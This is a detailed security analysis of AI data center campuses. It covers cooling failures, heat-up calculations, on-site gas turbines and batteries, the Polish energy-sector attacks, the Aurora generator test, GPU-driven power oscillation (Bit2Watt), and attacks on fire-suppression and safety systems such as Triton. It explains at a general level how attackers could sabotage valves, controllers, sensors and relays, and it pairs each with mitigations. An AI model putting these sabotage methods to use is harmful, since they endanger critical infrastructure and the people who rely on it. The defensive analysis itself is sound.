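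## What happens to AI servers when cooling fails

No publicly known attack has overheated an AI data center. But data centers sometimes lose cooling by accident, and an attacker who controlled the same valves or chillers could cause the same failures. These accidents are the best evidence of how quickly servers stop, how long they stay off and whether they still work afterwards.

### Closed valves in Singapore

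On the afternoon of October 14, 2023, customers of DBS and Citibank in Singapore lost access to online banking, and many payments and cash withdrawals failed. Both banks kept computers in an Equinix data center, where some of the halls had warmed up after a planned system upgrade, Business Today (2023) reported. Equinix later blamed a contractor's mistake. According to Nanyang Technological University's *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*, the mistake produced an incorrect signal that closed the valves on the buffer tanks, which hold chilled water in reserve in case the chillers stop, and disturbed the flow to the cooling system.

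Three weeks later, a minister gave Parliament the government's account, which is reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023). He said the temperature rose above the equipment's optimal range and the banks' systems shut down, but he gave no figure for the temperature. About 810,000 login attempts failed in the nearly 14 hours between 2:54 p.m. on the day of the outage and 4:47 a.m. the next day.

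The cooling fault explains only part of those 14 hours. Both banks tried to switch to backup data centers, but DBS had misconfigured its network and Citibank had connection problems. Both banks had tested their backup sites every year without finding these problems.

The minister did not mention damaged hardware. FinTech Futures' *MAS orders DBS Bank and Citibank to investigate banking services disruption* says the heat impaired networking equipment, which could mean the equipment broke or only that it stopped working until the hall cooled.

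The outage began when a contractor sent a signal to "close the valves from the chilled water buffer tanks", according to Equinix, as quoted by TechSpot. The equipment carried out the command, so no malware was needed. Many building controllers would also carry out a command from an intruder on their network. Recovery from an attack might take longer than recovery from an accident, because the intruder could close the valves again after staff reopen them.

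### Cooling towers set wrongly near Chicago

The outage that stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, developed more slowly. CME's computers are in a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, near Chicago. On November 26, 2025, staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode without following protocol, according to a confidential report described by Carrier Management (2025). CyrusOne said the cooling system was overloaded because they had not followed the procedure for draining the towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025).

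Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reported that CyrusOne first told clients about a problem at 4:19 a.m. on Thanksgiving, some 12 hours before the cooling outage. CME announced at 8:41 that evening, local time, that it had halted trading. Staff had most of a day to prevent the halt, but CME says their first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. The building never lost power, but *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) cites people familiar with the matter who put the indoor temperature above 100°F (38°C), despite frigid weather outside.

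CyrusOne restarted some chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. The halt lasted about ten hours. CME had expected a short outage and decided not to move to its backup site near New York, so trading resumed on the computers in Aurora. Most of them must have survived the heat, though a few may have failed, since neither company had any reason to publicize broken servers.

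The site had spare cooling equipment. CyrusOne's *Data Centers* lists "N+2" chillers for each hall on the Aurora campus, two more than the hall needs. Inflect, a marketplace for data center space, lists the same redundancy for the building that failed. But spare chillers give little protection against a fault in shared controls, pipes or operating procedures, according to Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* (2026). CyrusOne added more redundancy afterwards, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It also changed its winter procedures and put more engineers on site, which probably does more to prevent a repeat than the added redundancy.

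Industry executives also blamed the age of the building, which was about twenty years old and lacked automatic controls that could override a human mistake. A new AI campus would normally have such controls, so this accident is less likely there. But the controls are software, and an attacker who altered them could make them override correct actions by staff.

A smaller failure in 2025 shows that cooling equipment can share an electrical weak point. At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research center, an inverter in a UPS blew, and the UPS failure stopped every chiller and water pump. Staff switched off computers to reduce the heat, routed power around the failed UPS, and then restarted the cooling, followed by the computers. Their first review had not yet established why losing one UPS stopped all the cooling. An attacker who could shut down the right UPS might be able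 to stop the cooling without touching a chiller.

### How fast the water heats up

AI servers give staff much less time than CME's computers did. Once nothing removes the heat, the time before the cooling water becomes too hot is roughly

t = mcΔT / P

where *m* is the mass of water in kilograms, *c* is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree (about 4,186 joules), Δ*T* is the rise in temperature and *P* is the servers' heat output in watts. Engineers give temperature rises in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

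If a rack produces 120 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 50 kilograms of water, the water warms by 30 K in 50 × 4,186 × 30 / 120,000 seconds, or about 52 seconds. That heat output is realistic, since Supermicro lists 125 to 135 kilowatts for a rack with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI training.

The same formula works for a whole site. A tank with 1,000 tonnes of chilled water can absorb 100 megawatts of heat for about 7 minutes while warming by 10 K. The Aurora campus would produce a little more than 100 megawatts of heat at full load, since CyrusOne lists 114 megawatts of computing there.

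| Water | Heat output | Temperature rise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg beside one chip | 1 kW | 30 K | 13 seconds |
| 50 kg in a rack's loop | 120 kW | 30 K | 52 seconds |
| 1,000 tonnes in a tank | 100 MW | 10 K | 7 minutes |
| The same tank, servers at half power | 50 MW | 10 K | 14 minutes |
| The same tank, servers at a tenth of their power | 10 MW | 10 K | 70 minutes |

The formula leaves out the metal in the rack, which also absorbs heat. Half a tonne of steel and copper stores about as much heat per degree as 50 kilograms of water, so if that much metal warmed along with the water, the 52 seconds would roughly double. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (Ngwerume, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calculates a rack's temperature from the heat it produces minus the heat that flows into the air and the coolant. With those flows at zero, its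 equation reduces to the simple formula. The model came within about 2°C of the measured rack temperature, on average, at the Marconi100 supercomputer, but it was tested only in normal operation, not in a complete loss of cooling.

How long staff have to respond depends heavily on which machine fails. If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, all the cold water in the pipes and tanks can still cool the servers, and staff have minutes. If the pumps stop, only the water next to the chips absorbs much heat, and the first row of the table is a better estimate. A tank helps only while its valves are open, and in Singapore those valves closed.

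Seven minutes may not be enough to restore the cooling. AI chips can go from idle to full heat in milliseconds, while chillers and pumps take minutes to hours to respond, according to *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents this mismatch as a danger, but servers can stop producing heat almost as quickly, so the fastest remedy for lost cooling is to stop computing.

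### Why overheated servers usually survive

An overheating GPU automatically lowers its clock speed, which engineers call throttling, and then switches off. A 2022 readout from an older data center GPU, in *Clock/Performance of Tesla T4 on linux*, shows throttling at 93°C and shutdown at 96°C. Newer models have different limits but work in much the same way.

Throttling can begin in a room that feels only warm. In *PowerEdge*, a support notice for a server with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Dell warns that the GPUs may reach 85°C and slow down once the surrounding air reaches 28°C. The air in Aurora was at least 10 degrees hotter.

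When cooling is only partly lost, throttling may keep servers running slowly until staff repair the fault. When it is lost completely, throttling that halves the heat doubles the time in the formula, but the water keeps warming until the servers switch off. They then stop producing heat, and lose whatever they had computed since the last checkpoint.

Data centers have another safeguard that is easier to attack. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (Saridou, Bendiab and colleagues, 2021) describes networks of sensors that measure the temperature of the air entering the servers and shut down servers or whole racks when it gets too hot. An attacker who falsified those readings could delay the shutdown, or trigger one when nothing was wrong. The limits inside the GPUs would still apply. Disks, network switches and power supplies also have their own limits, but some may tolerate heat less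 well than a GPU. Networking equipment was reportedly impaired in Singapore, so some equipment might not survive.

Saridou and colleagues also warn that attackers could destroy thousands of servers by overheating them. The accidents suggest this would be difficult. In Aurora, the heat built up for hours, but the computers were running again the next day. The equipment that reportedly failed was the chillers in Aurora and an inverter at Brookhaven. Replacing a large chiller could take far longer than restarting the servers it cools, so lasting damage to a campus may be more likely in the plant room than in the servers.

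### Attacks that used the servers' own heat

Researchers studying deliberate overheating first asked whether an attacker could make servers produce more heat than the cooling could remove. Saridou and colleagues describe a method in which the attacker runs programs that make processors as hot as possible, either on other people's servers or on rented virtual ones. The hot exhaust air then raises the temperature at neighboring servers. One study they summarize found that an attack on 2% of a data center's servers could greatly affect temperatures throughout it. Another considered data centers where several companies keep their own machines and one tenant could deliberately overload the shared cooling.

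Saridou and colleagues give no temperatures for the 2% result, and it cannot hold in every data center. Two percent of the servers can add only a few percent to the total heat, so the attack can work only where cooling is already close to its limit. Many data centers were close to that limit because operators saved money by installing more servers than their power supply could support at full load, assuming most would be idle at any moment.

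That assumption does not hold for AI training, which keeps nearly all the chips busy for weeks. The cooling has to handle close to full load every day, so an attacker can add little extra heat. An isolated campus also has no outside customers who could run such programs. The method would mostly be open to someone who already controlled the servers, and that person could stop the training run directly.

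Liquid cooling weakens the attack further, because most of the heat goes into the water instead of into the air around the next server. But the servers still need the air handlers. A rack of NVIDIA's GB300 system sends 118 kilowatts of heat into liquid and 18 kilowatts into the air, according to Lenovo. A whole rack of conventional servers produces only about 5 kilowatts, according to Shen and colleagues. An attacker could therefore stop a GB300 rack by attacking either its liquid cooling or its air cooling.

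Liquid cooling also concentrates the risk in fewer machines. Supermicro's CDU for these racks has two pumps and a redundant power supply, so it can keep running when one pump breaks. But a controller fault that stopped both pumps would leave the servers with only the seconds of cooling shown in the table.

### Leaks and slow wear

Water near live electronics can cause lasting damage, which heat rarely does. NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* acknowledges that the company's liquid-cooled GB200 system may leak but says several fail-safes limit the harm. Sensors look for liquid inside each tray of servers, in each rack, and around the CDUs and pipes. When a tray of processors leaks, a small management computer inside it starts a timer that shuts the tray down.

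NVIDIA relies on the customer's building management system (BMS) to detect rack-level leaks in GB200 and GB300 systems. According to NVIDIA's *Base Command Manager Integration with Building Management System*, when a rack leaks, the server management software immediately cuts the rack's power and alerts the BMS, which opens the circuit breakers and closes the water valves in both directions.

This is sensible engineering, but it makes the servers' protection depend partly on the building's controllers. An attacker who controlled the BMS might raise a false alarm and shut down healthy racks, which would delay work without damaging equipment. Hiding a real leak would be worse, but a leak would have to occur first, and the sensors inside the trays would still work. The arrangement also requires a data link between the server management software and the BMS. An operator who wants the two networks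 fully separate would have to give up this automatic response or find another way to carry the alarm.

Corrosion and repeated heating damage servers more slowly. Coolant with the wrong chemistry corrodes metal and can clog the narrow channels over the chips. Repeated heating and cooling strains solder joints, because the materials on a circuit board expand by different amounts. An attacker might use either to shorten the servers' lives without triggering a shutdown, much as Stuxnet wore out centrifuges. The outages in Singapore and Aurora provide little evidence about damage from repeated heating, which builds up over many cycles, because each outage heated the equipment only once.

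Early warning of temperature problems is possible but unreliable. Saridou and colleagues describe a test on three months of data center readings in which the best of four methods predicted 18% of the anomalies, on average 12 minutes ahead. That might be enough time to save a checkpoint and shut down in an orderly way. But the method missed most anomalies, and it would presumably miss an even larger share of attacks designed to resemble normal operation.

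GPU temperature readings are a better check on a slow attack because they come from the chips, not the building's sensors. NVIDIA's *Runbook* covers software that compares each GPU's temperature with the limit at which its hardware slows down, and raises an alert when the GPU reaches it. If the BMS shows a cool hall while hundreds of GPUs have reached that limit, staff know to distrust the BMS. To hide the problem, an attacker would have to falsify both the BMS and GPU readings, which are on separate networks.

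## On-site gas turbines and battery storage

Cooling depends on electricity, and AI campuses increasingly generate their own because utilities cannot connect them fast enough. In *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the research company Cleanview, Thomas reports that a grid connection can take as long as seven years in the part of Virginia with the most data centers. He estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year, so a 100-megawatt campus would give up at least $1 billion for each year it waited for a connection.

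Thomas counted 59 US data centers that plan to build about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, but only about 2 gigawatts were running by mid-2026. Most of that was at Colossus, the complex around Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Its gas turbines could supply 1,498 megawatts. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) reported that 69 temporary turbines were running at its Southaven power site in July. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla battery containers in a satellite image from the same month. On December 1, The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that Colossus 2, part of the complex, had since connected to the grid as well, adding nearly a gigawatt of demand. At Stargate Abilene,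 a Texas campus for OpenAI, the developer Crusoe finished ten turbines totaling 360 megawatts in January 2026.

Besides covering outages, the batteries absorb rapid swings in power demand. An AI training site can change its power draw by tens of megawatts within seconds as its processors alternate between computing and exchanging data, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026). Many of the gas turbines that data centers choose cannot increase their output that quickly, so developers pair them with batteries, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries*. Crusoe also plans to install 5 gigawatts of large battery-backed UPS equipment that absorbs such swings, Latitude Media reports. On a campus without a grid connection, a battery failure could therefore shut down working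 turbines.

### The controllers that come with a power plant

A campus that generates its own power takes on control equipment that a utility would otherwise run.

| Controller | What it does | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine or engine control | Sets fuel and speed, starts and stops the machine | Stop the machine, or damage it if no separate trip intervenes |
| Battery management | Measures the cells and disconnects them when they leave safe limits | Disconnect the battery, or ignore overheating that could start a fire |
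| Battery inverter control | Decides how fast the battery takes in or supplies power | Leave the turbines to face sudden swings alone |
| Plant controller | Divides the load among turbines and batteries and coordinates with the grid | Unbalance the site or stop many machines at once |
| Manufacturer's monitoring link | Sends readings out for maintenance and may accept commands | Reach the other controllers from outside |

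The plant controller is the most valuable target because it commands all the machines, including any spares.

Developers are also buying in a hurry, which makes the equipment harder to vet. Thomas describes refurbished industrial turbines, engines from a company that normally supplies cruise ships, and an order for 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer that had never sold power equipment. A refurbished turbine may come with a controller whose history the buyer cannot trace. A flaw in Caterpillar's controllers could affect many campuses, because the company has a third of the market among the projects Thomas tracks. Battery containers may also contain undocumented radios, which a campus cannot rule out by unplugging the monitoring link.

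### The attack on Polish energy sites

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

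The attackers got into the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Each site had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. The attackers disabled the remote terminal units, the controllers through which the grid operator monitors and commands a farm. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. In two cases they also disabled protective relays. They wiped some of the computers that display a substation's status, and cut off the small devices that connect older equipment to the network.

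The farms kept generating after the grid operators lost contact with them. CERT Polska judged that the attackers' access created a risk of interrupted generation, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid. It is unclear why the attackers didn't try to interrupt it. They may not have known how to stop the generators, or may have thought that destroying the controllers would be enough.

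Some of the remote terminal units could check new firmware for a digital signature, a protection that APC's UPS units lacked, but nobody had turned the feature on. A flaw in the controllers would have let an attacker bypass it anyway.

The attackers had long been inside the large heating plant's computer network and had stolen data about its operations. They tried to wipe its computers, but security software stopped the malware on more than 100 machines where it had already started running.

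That was the public account until August 2026, and it suggested that no generation had stopped. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed that the attackers had also shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the plant's staff first assumed one of them had made a mistake. The investigators suspected sabotage only because they knew about the other attacks.

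The attackers had reached the smaller plant through a wind farm. Both sites had modems on a private cellular network that the grid operator used to communicate with its customers' equipment. The network was separate from the internet, but any device on it could contact any other. The attackers used the wind farm's modem to find a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password, and went through that controller into the plant's control network. They spent a week studying the control network before they acted. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private cellular network this way, but it found the same misconfiguration at many Polish organizations and believes it is widespread abroad.

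According to the plant's staff, the attackers stopped its PLCs and locked them with a password, much as the intruders in the German office building had done. Recovery was easier than in Germany because these controllers had a factory reset. Staff began resetting them and reloading the programs from backups at about 7:30 a.m., half an hour after the attack began to take effect. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. CERT Polska calls the outage short but gives no duration, and no customers lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which is partly why the investigation took more than three months. SecurityWeek reported that the campaign as a whole damaged some industrial devices beyond repair.

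Investigators disagree about who was responsible. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska points to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence. The dispute matters little to a campus operator because the techniques were simple enough for many groups to copy.

The cellular network is the most relevant part of the Polish case for an isolated campus. If a utility has the campus install a modem for reading meters or controlling a battery, the modem bypasses the campus's firewall just as a hidden radio would. Staff may also consider it the utility's equipment and leave it out of their security plans. CERT Polska advises trusting the cellular network no more than the internet if the site cannot check how it is configured. A campus with no grid connection doesn't need the utility's modem,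 but its engine or battery supplier may want to install one.

### How the Aurora test wrecked a generator

The Polish attackers stopped a turbine without breaking it. A campus would need much longer to recover from a broken one. In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security's Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory showed that attackers could wreck a generator through the equipment that connects it to the grid. Engineers destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by opening and closing a circuit breaker. According to Waltman's *Aurora*, which draws on released government files, the test lasted three minutes, took almost a year to plan, and was part of a project that cost over $2 million.

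A generator's alternating current must rise and fall in step with the grid's. The generator begins to drift out of step when a breaker disconnects it. If the breaker closes again before the two match, the grid abruptly forces the heavy rotor back into step. According to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, the test repeated this several times, and the mechanical stress ruined the generator.

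Wired later reported that 30 lines of code had blown up the generator. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) disputes this and attributes the damage to a gap in the electrical protection, not to code. Software that searches a network for malware may not flag a valid command to a breaker, so the generator needs electrical protection.

The test was more a demonstration than an experiment. Perry Pederson, who led the project, writes in an essay published by Langner (2014) that those who understood the physics knew they were going to destroy the generator. He adds that the hack was fairly trivial for anyone with the engineering background and access to substation equipment. The test was not designed to measure how hard that access is to get, so it shows what an intruder could do to an unprotected generator but gives little evidence of how many intruders could get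 that far.

The remedy is a relay that detects when a generator or motor is slipping out of step and disconnects it before the damaging reconnection. The Defense Department sponsored one such relay, which went from idea to commercial product within months, according to Pederson. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, first notified the industry of the problem in June 2007. In October 2010 it recommended both electrical protection and tighter security, and told companies to report their progress every six months until they finished (NERC 2010).

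Companies had to report but did not have to install anything. In 2013, Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability* found only two utilities installing the devices, even though each device cost less than a few thousand dollars. The article's four authors worked for or supported those two utilities, so they had a stake in the remedy. Their count is also old now. Energy Central's *After more than 18 years, Aurora is still an existential threat* argues that the gap remains.

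A campus that leaves the grid still faces this danger. Ten turbines that supply it together must stay in step, and if one drifted and then reconnected, the other nine could wrench it much as a grid would. The motors in the campus's large chillers and pumps are exposed too, though electronic speed drives may shield some of them. Power Magazine names data centers among the customers at risk.

A new campus can guard against Aurora cheaply by specifying this protection when it orders its generators. At the 2013 price, relays for ten turbines would cost at most tens of thousands of dollars. The relays should have no network connection that would let an intruder change their settings, since the Polish attackers also disabled protective relays.

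### When the servers disturb the power supply

An attacker might also use the servers to disturb the power plant. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) studies an attacker who rents GPUs and makes them switch between heavy and light work thousands of times a second. The rapid changes in current can upset the electronics that control nearby inverters. The attacker doesn't have to hack the power equipment or the servers.

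The researchers, at Zhejiang University in China, first measured real GPUs and found they could make a single chip's power draw swing up to 6,000 times a second. They then simulated a small power system with a 1-megawatt load, about a quarter of it GPUs and the rest ordinary appliances. The effects were worse when more of the supply came from inverters, as it does with solar panels and batteries.

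One effect was distortion of the current. Engineers measure it as

THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + …) / I₁

where I₁ is the current at the grid's own frequency and the other terms are unwanted currents at multiples of it. THD stands for total harmonic distortion. With 1,000 GPUs switching together and 90% of the power coming from inverters, it reached 46.8%, against a recommended maximum of 13%. Ji and colleagues take this to mean that nearly half the current does no useful work and turns into heat, which overstates it. The unwanted currents combine with the useful current as squares, so the total rises by a factor of √(1 + 0.468²), or about 10%. Heating in a simple resistance would rise by about 22%. That could age equipment or trip a breaker, but it is far from half the power.

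The other effect was instability. A power system's damping ratio, ζ, describes how quickly a disturbance dies away. In a simple model, each swing is e^(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)) times the size of the one before. With 200 GPUs, the simulated ratio was 0.46, so each swing would shrink to about 4% of the previous one. With 1,000 GPUs, it was −0.27, so each swing would be nearly six times as large as the last until equipment reached its limits or protection systems cut the power.

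These results are a worst case. The simulation assumed that all the GPUs switched at exactly the same moment, which the researchers admit would be hard to achieve. Their formula for the load also lets the GPUs' power fall below zero for part of each cycle, as if the chips were returning electricity. Real GPUs cannot do that, so the simulated swings were probably larger than 1,000 chips could produce.

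The physical test was much smaller. It used six GPUs in three workstations, a simulated grid supply, an inverter fed by simulated solar panels, a battery and household appliances, with a total load of about 8 kilowatts. The workstations' own power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation. Some of the disturbance reappeared at lower frequencies in the UPS, and the ripple in the UPS's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. This is good evidence that the effect can pass through a UPS. But Ji and colleagues inferred the shutdowns from calculations and did not cause one in the test. The results from six GPUs also may not hold for 100,000.

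On an isolated campus, anyone able to use this method could simply stop the training run, a drawback it shares with overheating the servers with their own work. Disturbing the power might still appeal to a saboteur who wanted staff to blame the generators, because the study's rack-level power meter took only one reading a second, far too few to reveal such fast switching. Dedicated sensors on the power lines detected the attack much better.

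Data centers have already disturbed the grid by accident. Idaho National Laboratory describes an incident in which the voltage on part of Dominion Energy's network oscillated about 15 times a second for nearly two hours. Investigators later traced the oscillation to UPS units at data centers. Batteries, large capacitors and filters can smooth out accidental and deliberate swings, so equipment that campuses already buy for ordinary training would also help against Bit2Watt. It would help much less if the attacker also controlled the batteries.

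### With and without a grid connection

A campus with its own power plant can keep running through failures elsewhere on the grid. In July 2024, lightning disturbed a transmission line in Virginia, and about 60 data centers switched to backup power, removing around 1.5 gigawatts of demand at once. Idaho National Laboratory reports that many stayed off the grid after the fault had cleared because their UPS units were set to stay disconnected after three disturbances. The fault would not have affected a campus that never depended on that line. Such a campus would also be unaffected if a group like Volt Typhoon used its access to a utility to cause a blackout.

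A grid connection can also let outsiders legally cut off a campus's electricity. Thomas notes that when the grid is under stress, a 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator disconnect customers that draw more than 75 megawatts. An attacker who got into the operator's systems might be able to misuse that authority.

An off-grid campus avoids these problems but has no backup beyond its own machines. For example, a campus that needs 300 megawatts and has ten 36-megawatt turbines can still meet its demand with one turbine stopped. With two stopped, it has only 288 megawatts and has to cut its load. If it were connected to the grid, it could buy the missing 12 megawatts.

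Many small generators make this kind of sabotage harder. Meta plans a 366-megawatt plant in El Paso with 813 generators, which will run off the grid for its first five years. If the plant had to supply 300 megawatts, an attacker would have to stop 147 generators to cause a shortage. But according to Thomas, the generators are almost certainly all the same model, so one flaw could affect them all. An attacker who controlled the plant controller also might not have to stop them one by one.

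Most of these plants also burn gas that arrives by pipeline, and a fault or an attack on the pipeline could stop all the generators together. Batteries would then power the servers for a limited time. Novaknown reports that the batteries at Colossus could let the campus leave the grid for four hours when the utility asks, but neither SpaceXAI nor Tesla has published the batteries' specifications.

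A campus is probably most resilient if it can run on either the grid or its own plant, as Colossus may now be able to do for at least part of its load. This protects it only if one supply can fail without the other. A single controller that manages both could cut off both, and the utility's data link reintroduces the kind of route used in the Polish attack. An operator could keep the power line and limit the data link to one-way metering, if the utility agrees.

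Restarting is also harder off the grid. The Polish plant recovered while the national grid was still running, but an off-grid campus that lost all its generators would need a charged battery or a small independent generator to start the first turbine. It would then have to reconnect the cooling and servers in stages to avoid overloading that turbine. As with the cooling systems, staff would need manual controls and offline copies of the controllers' programs.

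## Fire suppression and safety systems

Some data center equipment exists only to put out fires or to stop other machines before they become dangerous. An attacker could trigger this equipment when nothing is wrong, halting the site, or disable it so that a real danger goes unchecked. A 2016 accident at a Romanian bank gives an idea of what a false discharge can do. In 2017, attackers took over safety equipment at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

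### The noise that broke ING's disks

On September 10, 2016, ING Bank tested the fire suppression system at its main data center in Bucharest. The system released Inergen, a mixture of nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide that smothers a fire without wetting the electronics. The gas escaped from its high-pressure bottles so loudly that dozens of hard disks failed. Svensson's *Testing Our Gas-Based Fire Suppression System* describes a similar system at a Swedish supercomputing center that lowers the oxygen in the room to around 11 percent, which is low enough to put out a fire, though people can still breathe for a short time.

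Noise from a fire drill shut down an ING Bank data center. "The drill went as designed, but we had collateral damage", a spokeswoman said in Motherboard's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center*. Customers could not use their debit cards or online banking from 1 p.m. to 11 p.m. DCD's *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center* cites a Romanian report that more than a million people lost service. ING needed ten hours to restore service from its backup data center, even though the backup was within a couple of miles.

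A hard disk stores data on spinning platters, in tracks about a ten-thousandth of a millimeter wide or less. To read or write a track, a head on a thin arm has to stay over it. News Sniffer's *Fire drill knocks ING bank's data centre offline*, an archived BBC report, quotes a 2015 study in which Siemens hypothesized that sound shakes the disk's casing and the vibration travels to the spindle and heads, pushing the heads off their tracks. The disk then returns errors until the heads settle. If a head touches the platter, it can scrape the data off permanently.

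Accounts differ on what happened to the ING disks. Motherboard wrote that the noise destroyed them, while Silicon UK's *ING Bank Data Centre Taken Offline By Noisy Fire System* says only that it dislodged their heads. The noise level is also uncertain. Silicon UK attributes the figure of at least 130 decibels to unnamed people who spoke to Motherboard, but Engadget's *ING Bank's main data center was shut down by a loud noise* (2016) attributes it to the bank. Engadget also blames the noise on a pressure discrepancy.

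Sound pressure in pascals is

p = 0.00002 × 10^(L/20)

where *L* is the level in decibels. At 130 decibels that comes to 63 pascals, about 3,000 times the pressure of ordinary conversation at 60 decibels but less than a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The force is small, and it does harm only because the tracks are so narrow.

Siemens warned that the nozzles of some suppression systems could cause "fatal" damage to disks. The company sells fire protection equipment, so it had an interest in the subject, but ING's outage the next year confirmed its warning. Siemens also noted that storage cabinets vary widely in design, so the same noise may ruin one array and leave another undamaged. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois mention another fire-system test in which the siren alone damaged several disks, including backup disks. The slides also link to a video in which an engineer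 shouts at a rack of disks and their response times jump.

Solid-state drives have no moving parts, so this kind of damage does not affect them. AI training servers generally use them because spinning disks are too slow to keep the GPUs supplied with data. Spinning disks are still cheaper for storing very large amounts of data, such as raw training data and old checkpoints. A loud discharge would therefore be more likely to damage a campus's archive than to stop its training run, unless the only recent checkpoint was on the disks. Quieter nozzles and a separate room for bulk storage reduce the risk.

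A false discharge could still stop the servers by interrupting their air cooling. The gas works only if it stays in the room, which is why Svensson's center tested its halls for leaks and why fire systems commonly switch off ventilation and close the air dampers before releasing it. Without that airflow, a liquid-cooled rack that sends part of its heat into the air would soon have to slow down or stop. Staff would also have to leave, and the hall would have no gas protection until someone replaced the bottles.

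### Triton and the last layer of protection

A safety instrumented system is a separate controller that shuts down an industrial process when it becomes dangerous. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes how attackers used malware called Triton against such controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex models, at a Saudi refinery in August 2017. Giles (2019), who interviewed one of the investigators, calls safety instrumented systems the last line of defense against life-threatening disasters.

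An E&E News account, copied in knak.jp's *PetroRabigh へのmalware TRITON による攻撃 Bayer、中国からのmalware WINNTI を撃破*, identifies the site as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. At 7:43 p.m. on August 4, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. The engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The attackers had remotely accessed the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and tried to install their own code from there.

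The Triton attackers probably shut the plant down by accident. The security company FireEye, quoted in Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia*, judged with moderate confidence that they did so while developing a way to cause physical damage. Triconex controllers run the same program on several processors and compare the results. FireEye traced the shutdown to a mismatch between the processors, which made the controllers bring the industrial process to a safe stop. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* gives a simpler account, in which another safety system detected the changed code.

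FireEye later said with "high confidence" that a Russian state research institute had supported the operation, according to ITPro's *FireEye accuses Russia of hacking Saudi chemical plant*, contradicting the headline that blamed Iran. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that FireEye also found the same group inside another critical facility, so the Saudi plant was not its only target.

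ITPro reports FireEye's view that Triton could have led to an explosion. To cause one, the attackers would have had to keep the safety controllers running but stop them from responding to danger, and then use the plant's ordinary controls to make the process dangerous. They failed at the first step. Triton is good evidence that a capable group will attack the safety layer and can reach it over a network, but weak evidence that such a group can destroy a plant this way.

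An outage is much easier to cause, because a safety controller that detects a fault in itself stops the process. This design suits a refinery, where an unnecessary shutdown does far less harm than an explosion, but an attacker targeting an AI campus may only want an outage.

Safety controllers often have a physical key switch that must be in the programming position before they accept new code. Two inexpensive precautions, leaving the key turned to "run" and keeping the programming workstation off every network, would block an attack like Triton unless someone on site helped.

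### Which protections in a data center run software

Data centers rarely have safety instrumented systems as elaborate as a refinery's. The nearest equivalents are on the gas turbines that some campuses now operate, and in the fire and battery systems. Sites differ, but protection is usually arranged roughly like this:

| Danger | Protection | Needs working software? |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine spinning too fast | An electronic trip, separate from the speed control | Usually |
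| Fuel gas leaking near a turbine | Gas detectors that close the fuel valve | Usually |
| Fire in a server hall | Smoke detectors and a fire panel that releases gas | Yes |
| Fire in a server hall | Sprinkler heads that open when heat bursts a glass bulb | No |
| Overheating battery | A battery controller that disconnects the cells | Yes |
| Explosive gas in a battery room | Detectors and exhaust fans | Usually |
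| Explosion in a battery room | Vents and fire-resistant walls | No |
| Excess pressure in a chiller | A cutout switch and a relief valve | Usually not |
| Electrical emergency | A button wired to the breakers | No |

US fire codes restrict underground lithium-ion battery storage unless the builder adds protections such as gas detection, exhaust ventilation, explosion vents and walls that resist fire for two hours, according to *South Korea data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (Talib, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. A cyberattack could disable the detectors and fans, but not the vents and walls.

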